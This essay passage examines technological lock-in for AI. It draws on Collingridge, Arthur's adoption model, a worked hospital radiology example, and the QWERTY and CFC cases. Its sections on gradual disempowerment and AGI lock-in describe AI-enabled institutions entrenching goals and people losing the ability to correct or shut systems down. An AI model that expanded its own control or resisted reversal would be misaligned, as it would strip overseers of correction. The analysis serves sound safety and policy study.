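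Collingridge advised dealing with this by choosing technologies with a low "control cost", which is the cost of applying a remedy if the choice turns out to be wrong. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Where nobody can estimate the control cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, and many small units to a few large ones. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Data centres have all four, while a chatbot's standing instructions have none, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's in an evening.

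He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners assume that demand will grow, so they build plenty of supply. Consumers adjust by using more, which seems to confirm the forecast. Data centres could produce a similar circle if spare capacity makes AI cheap, firms adopt it because it is cheap, and investors treat the adoption as a reason to build more.

The dilemma is a tendency, and societies have often escaped it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a new technology may do harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits pollutants that scientists already know how to measure. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to assess, but a fairly small number of competent organisations ran them, engineers added several layers of protection, and almost everyone accepted strict control. The article puts AI in a more difficult group, along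 with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, because each name covers many activities with different risks, and a single rule for all of them can easily miss the risks it is meant to control. Hosted models are closer to nuclear power in one respect, since a few companies run them in known buildings, but the thousands of ways customers use them are much harder to oversee.

### Arthur's model of adoption

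In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur published a model that gives one reason why change becomes more expensive, which Collingridge's dilemma doesn't explain. In the model, newcomers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. For example, A could be using AI for some job and B doing the job without it. As more firms choose A, more software works with AI and more staff know how to use it, while fewer colleges teach how to do the job without it.

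A newcomer who prefers B gets $a_S + s\,n_A$ from choosing A and $b_S + s\,n_B$ from choosing B. Here $a_S$ and $b_S$ are the values of the two technologies to that person before anyone else has adopted them, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and $s$ is the benefit that each of those adopters adds. As *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets out, this person chooses A when

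$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

From then on every newcomer chooses A, whatever they would have preferred.

Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives an example that is easy to turn into dollars. Suppose B is worth $2,000 more to this newcomer, and each earlier adopter adds $100 to the value of a technology. The newcomer switches to A once its lead exceeds 2,000/100 = 20 adopters. Winning that person back for B then takes a payment of just over

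$$s\,(n_A - n_B) - (b_S - a_S)$$

| A's lead in adopters | Payment needed to win back one newcomer who prefers B |
|---|---|
| 20 | $0 |
| 30 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $8,000 |
| 1,000 | $98,000 |

The total cost of reversing the trend grows even faster, because a larger lead requires more payments as well as larger ones. Suppose half the newcomers prefer each technology, and a government pays everyone who would otherwise choose A just enough to choose B. Closing a lead of 100 would then cost about $0.5 million, and a lead of 1,000 about $50 million.

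In an early version of the model, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, found that small subsidies have no effect after lock-in, while large ones can drive out the leading technology. With a lead of 100, offering $5,000 changes nobody's choice, but offering everyone $15,000 changes every choice, and B takes over the market if the government keeps up the subsidy for long enough.

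The early lead can arise by chance. If each newcomer is equally likely to prefer A or B, the lead drifts at random until one technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, which takes a little over 400 adoptions on average. A technology that is 10 ahead wins about three times in four.

In practice, the benefits of additional users may level off, and Arthur notes that both technologies can then survive. In the example, if adopters beyond a lead of 50 added no benefit, the payment would never exceed $3,000. Nobody has measured $s$ for AI, and it probably varies widely. It could be large for software that hospitals use to exchange records and close to zero for a program that one person uses to tidy up emails.

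### Five years in a hospital network

Arthur's newcomers keep the skills and preferences they arrive with, but an organisation that adopts AI may lose the ability to work without it. A hypothetical hospital network takes 3,000 scans a day and has 60 radiologists, who can each read 50 a day unaided. It then begins using an AI system to read the scans.

In the first year, the AI drafts reports on a fifth of the scans and the radiologists check them carefully. The drafts are good, so in the second year the network expands the system and doesn't replace ten radiologists who leave. Those who remain read fewer scans from scratch and become slower at it. By the third year, the network is buying scanners that send their images straight to the AI, and trainee doctors are choosing other specialities.

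That year, a radiologist suspects that the AI is missing some early tumours. The supplier would need a month to repair such a fault, whether or not the system is running, so the medical director considers switching it off for that month. An outside firm would charge $100 per scan to read those that the network's own staff couldn't. If the fault is real, it does $4 million of harm a month when the AI reads every scan, and proportionally less when it reads fewer. The managers' estimated probability that the fault is real rises from zero in the first year to 10%, 30%, 60% and finally 95%.

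| Year | Scans the AI reads first | Radiologists | Scans they could read unaided per day | Cost of a one-month stop | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60 | 3,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 2,500 | $1.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 3 | 70% | 38 | 1,710 | $3.9 million | $0.8 million |
| 4 | 85% | 28 | 1,120 | $5.6 million | $2.0 million |
| 5 | 95% | 20 | 700 | $6.9 million | $3.6 million |

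Stopping the system would have cost nothing in the first year, but nobody had a reason to order it. In the second year, proof of the fault would have justified a stop, since the certain harm of $2 million exceeded the $1.5 million cost. From the third year on, even proof wouldn't justify one. The medical director would have to ask the board for $3.9 million based on a 30% suspicion of a fault, and the board would probably ask for another study. While that study runs, the network adopts more AI, and the cost of stopping rises to $5.6 million.

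In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) describe a similar sequence in general terms. Organisations redesign their displays around a model's output, cut staff and let their procedures for unusual cases lapse, until a provisional choice becomes hard to reverse.

The loop has four links: adoption reduces skill, lost skill makes a stop more disruptive, the added disruption makes managers less willing to order one, and continued use brings more adoption. The loop's gain is the product of the links' strengths. If a 1% change at the start of each link causes changes of 1.2%, 1.1%, 0.9% and 1% at the end, the gain is about 1.19, so each round of change is larger than the last. If regular practice without AI halves the first figure, the gain falls to about 0.59, and the total change levels off at about 2.5 times the original one. The network therefore doesn't have to fix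 every link if it weakens one enough.

The network could also stop using the AI only for the scans affected by the fault, which would be cheaper than a full stop. If the fault affects one kind of scan that makes up 5% of the total, the 20 remaining radiologists could read all 150 of those scans each day in about a fifth of their time. It can therefore be feasible to restrict a deployment that is too locked in to shut down. Restricting the AI wouldn't work if the fault affected every kind of scan. The outside firm might not help either, because the network couldn't buy the missing readings at any price if the firm relied on the same AI or if every hospital in the country needed it in the same month.

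### Conditions for lock-in

People with the power to reverse a deployment have a reason to leave it running when

$$C > f \times p \times H$$

$C$ is what they would lose by reversing it, $H$ is the harm if the suspected fault is real, $p$ is how likely they think that is, and $f$ is the share of the harm that they would bear. Four conditions make this inequality more likely to hold and to go on holding:

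- **Reversal costs grow faster than evidence of harm.** $C$ rises with every member of staff who leaves, while $p$ rises only when someone investigates and finds something.
- **No fallback works.** The hospital network's $C$ was zero as long as its radiologists could read every scan.
- **Many people hold copies.** Each holder has a different $C$, $f$ and $p$. A complete stop requires all of them to agree to it, or someone able to force those who don't.
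- **The decision-makers gain from continuing.** Their revenue or reputation adds to $C$, and $f$ is small if most of the harm falls on other people.

A deployment can become locked in without meeting all four conditions. The hospital network, for example, didn't have to track down any copies, and its $f$ was 1 on the assumption that it paid for all the harm. Meeting a condition doesn't guarantee lock-in either, because harm that is serious and obvious enough can outweigh a very large $C$.

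The models discussed earlier each cover only part of this. The enrichment-paradox model includes the loss of skill but not the cost of stopping the system, and Acemoglu and Lensman treat the chance of getting stuck as fixed. No existing model combines all four conditions with measured values, so the inequality is more useful as a checklist than for predicting lock-in.

### Three accounts of the long run

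A hospital network that can't switch off its AI for a month has a serious but local problem. Some researchers think similar processes could affect whole societies and last far longer.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control over their economies, cultures and governments through small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. People can influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of that work, a government or company has less reason to serve people's interests. Losses in one area can cause losses in another, as when those who gain economic power use it to shape politics. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible. Sahoo, who builds on their work, adds that AI systems used in government could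 keep applying the values of 2026 long after people's moral views have changed.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it would be technologically possible for an institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and uncontested power to preserve its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Past institutions changed because leaders died, successors disagreed and rivals grew stronger. An institution with AGI could store exact copies of its goals in many places, restart an AI system from its original state whenever a difficult decision came up, and watch for anyone who might threaten it.

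Several copies could also vote on each decision, which protects against random errors because the other copies can outvote one that errs. Voting doesn't correct errors that all the copies share, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing for such errors or keeping the AI away from anything that might change its goals. They also assume that someone has found a way to give AGI the intended goals, which nobody can yet do reliably.

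Shu and Wei are more concerned with how organisations hand over control, and they propose a measure of it:

$$\text{control} = \lambda \times \iota \times \rho \times \phi$$

$\lambda$ is the number of decisions a system makes in a given time, $\iota$ their average impact, $\rho$ how widely they apply, and $\phi$ the share that take effect without anyone outside the system having a real chance to reverse them. Suppose $\iota$ and $\rho$ are both 1 for the hospital's AI. In the first year it drafts 600 reports a day and 5% take effect without a proper check, so the product of the four quantities is 30. In the fifth year it drafts 2,850 a day and the unchecked share is 90%, so the product is 2,565. By this measure, the system's control has grown about 85-fold, while its workload has grown less than fivefold.

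One proposal has three rules: AI should have no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or large computing clusters, and no power to expand its own permissions faster than a fixed rate without outside approval. According to an accompanying theorem, people stay in control if all three rules hold, even if nobody can prove that the AI always decides correctly.

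The proof has gaps because expansion at a fixed rate, however slow, has no upper limit if it continues for ever, and the rules don't restrict the number of individually reversible decisions. The hospital's AI could have followed all three rules while drafting its reports, and the network would still have become dependent on it. The first rule, which keeps AI out of irreversible decisions, still reduces the risk of sudden disasters. If each action has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing an irreversible loss, a billion actions carry a 63% chance of at least one such loss.

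The evidence for these accounts differs. Researchers could now observe every step in Shu and Wei's account of organisations, although Shu and Wei concede that nobody has yet fitted their model to real cases. Kulveit and colleagues rely on a plausible argument about incentives over a longer period, though democracies have kept some protections for people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that extreme stability would be feasible and say little about whether anyone would want it.

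### Lock-in for years and lock-in for ever

How long a lock-in lasts depends on what sustains it. In the simplest case, an owner may keep an inferior machine because it is already paid for, but Puffert points out that this kind of lock-in ends when the machine wears out. For AI chips, that would take several years.

Parts that have to fit together can keep a choice in place for much longer. The most common railway gauge, 1.435 metres, comes from horse-drawn coal carts that ran near Newcastle more than 200 years ago. Most engineers have favoured something wider, but new wheels have to fit the existing track and vice versa, so the gauge has remained even though none of the original equipment is still in use. Similarly, the hospital network could replace its AI model every year and still be unable to do without one, because its scanners, record systems and staff training would all be designed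 around having a model.

People can still reverse a long-standing choice if they act together. In 1886, after months of preparation, railways in the southern United States converted more than 11,000 miles of track to a narrower gauge in about two days.

Anyone who claims that lock-in is permanent has to explain why nobody could ever do something similar. People a century from now won't have today's investments to protect, and they may have much better technology. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these people might have too little power to act. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that an institution with AGI could prevent them from acting. Both answers depend on AI that is far more capable and more widely used than the hospital's. There is no historical example to test them against, and no institution has lasted even 10,000 years.

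A blogger who argues that this century could determine the very long-run future names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that argument, and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" (Cold Takes, *Weak point in “most important century”*).

A ten-year lock-in can still do great harm, so it is worth preventing whether or not permanent lock-in is possible. The hospital network, for example, needs enough radiologists for next year in either case.

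### The argument over the keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it won largely because schools taught touch typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists were available, and people learned QWERTY because offices used it. The layout was designed partly to stop an early typewriter's keys from jamming, a problem that later machines didn't have. The Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout from the 1930s, never caught on, although Arthur mentions a report that it was 35% faster.

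*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. Puffert recounts that the experiments favouring Dvorak were unreliable and that ergonomic studies gave it an advantage of 2 to 6% at most. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that retraining typists would never pay for itself. If so, people keep using QWERTY because switching would cost more than it is worth, and there is no mistake to correct.

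They argue more broadly that markets have ways to avoid bad lock-ins. If B will be better than A once many people use it, the owner of B can sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. This works reasonably well for competition between AI models, because each has an owner who can cut prices, but badly for the ability to do without AI. Nobody owns the skill of reading scans unaided, so nobody can sell it to hospitals at a loss now and expect to recover the money by charging more later.

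Liebowitz and Margolis also separate outcomes that people could have improved at a reasonable cost from those that look bad only in hindsight. The hospital network's outcome is the second kind if it could not have foreseen the fault. By the third year, carrying on is cheaper, and an economist could say the board is behaving rationally. But Puffert replies that the important cases of lock-in usually involve poor foresight, which also worried Collingridge. The market argument is weaker still when patients, rather than the hospital, bear the harm.

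The keyboard dispute therefore weakens the claim that lock-in often leaves people with a much worse technology, but it doesn't show that a widely used technology is easy to replace. If regulators found that QWERTY caused serious injuries, replacing it would still mean retraining billions of people.

### How the world gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a more hopeful case, because governments phased them out even though people discovered their harm late. Manufacturers had used these chemicals since the 1930s, eventually in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it into a ban. Rich countries had largely stopped making CFCs by 1996 and developing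 countries by 2010.

| What helped with CFCs | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| Substitutes did most of the same jobs | Yes for one faulty model, which an older or rival one can often replace; only partly if every capable model has to stop |
| A small number of chemical companies made most of the supply | Yes for the most capable hosted models and for advanced chips; no for copies of open-weight models |
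| A treaty bound almost every country, restricted trade with those outside it and helped poorer countries pay | No |
| Equipment leaked and needed refills, so ending production gradually ended use | No for weights, which never run out; partly for chips, which wear out |
| Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air | Only partly, since inspectors can find large data centres but not a hidden server |

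Detection proved important. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Further measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secretly run AI model leaves no comparable trace in the global atmosphere.

The manufacturers also had less to lose because some of them could sell the substitutes, which lowers $C$ in the inequality for lock-in. An AI developer that replaces a faulty model with another of its own is in a similar position, as Anthropic was when it withdrew Fable 5.

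The reversal was slow and incomplete. The first warning came 13 years before a treaty, and rich countries took another nine years to end most production. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s. Some early substitutes also damaged ozone, though less, and others were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments restricted those too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts ozone depletion among the harder environmental problems because nobody knew how CFCs did harm until they were already in wide use.

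Withdrawing a single hosted AI model mainly requires another model to use instead and one company able to switch it off, and both already exist. Withdrawing a whole class of models would be more like ending the use of CFCs, and governments would have to provide much of the missing control and many of the missing substitutes. Their most effective route might be through the few companies that make advanced chips, because every large model needs chips and owners have to replace them. This would take years, as it did with CFCs, and people would need something to use in the meantime. Chemical companies had more reason to develop substitutes once they expected rules against CFCs. Hospitals and AI developers might likewise work harder on fallbacks if they expected regulators to ask for them.
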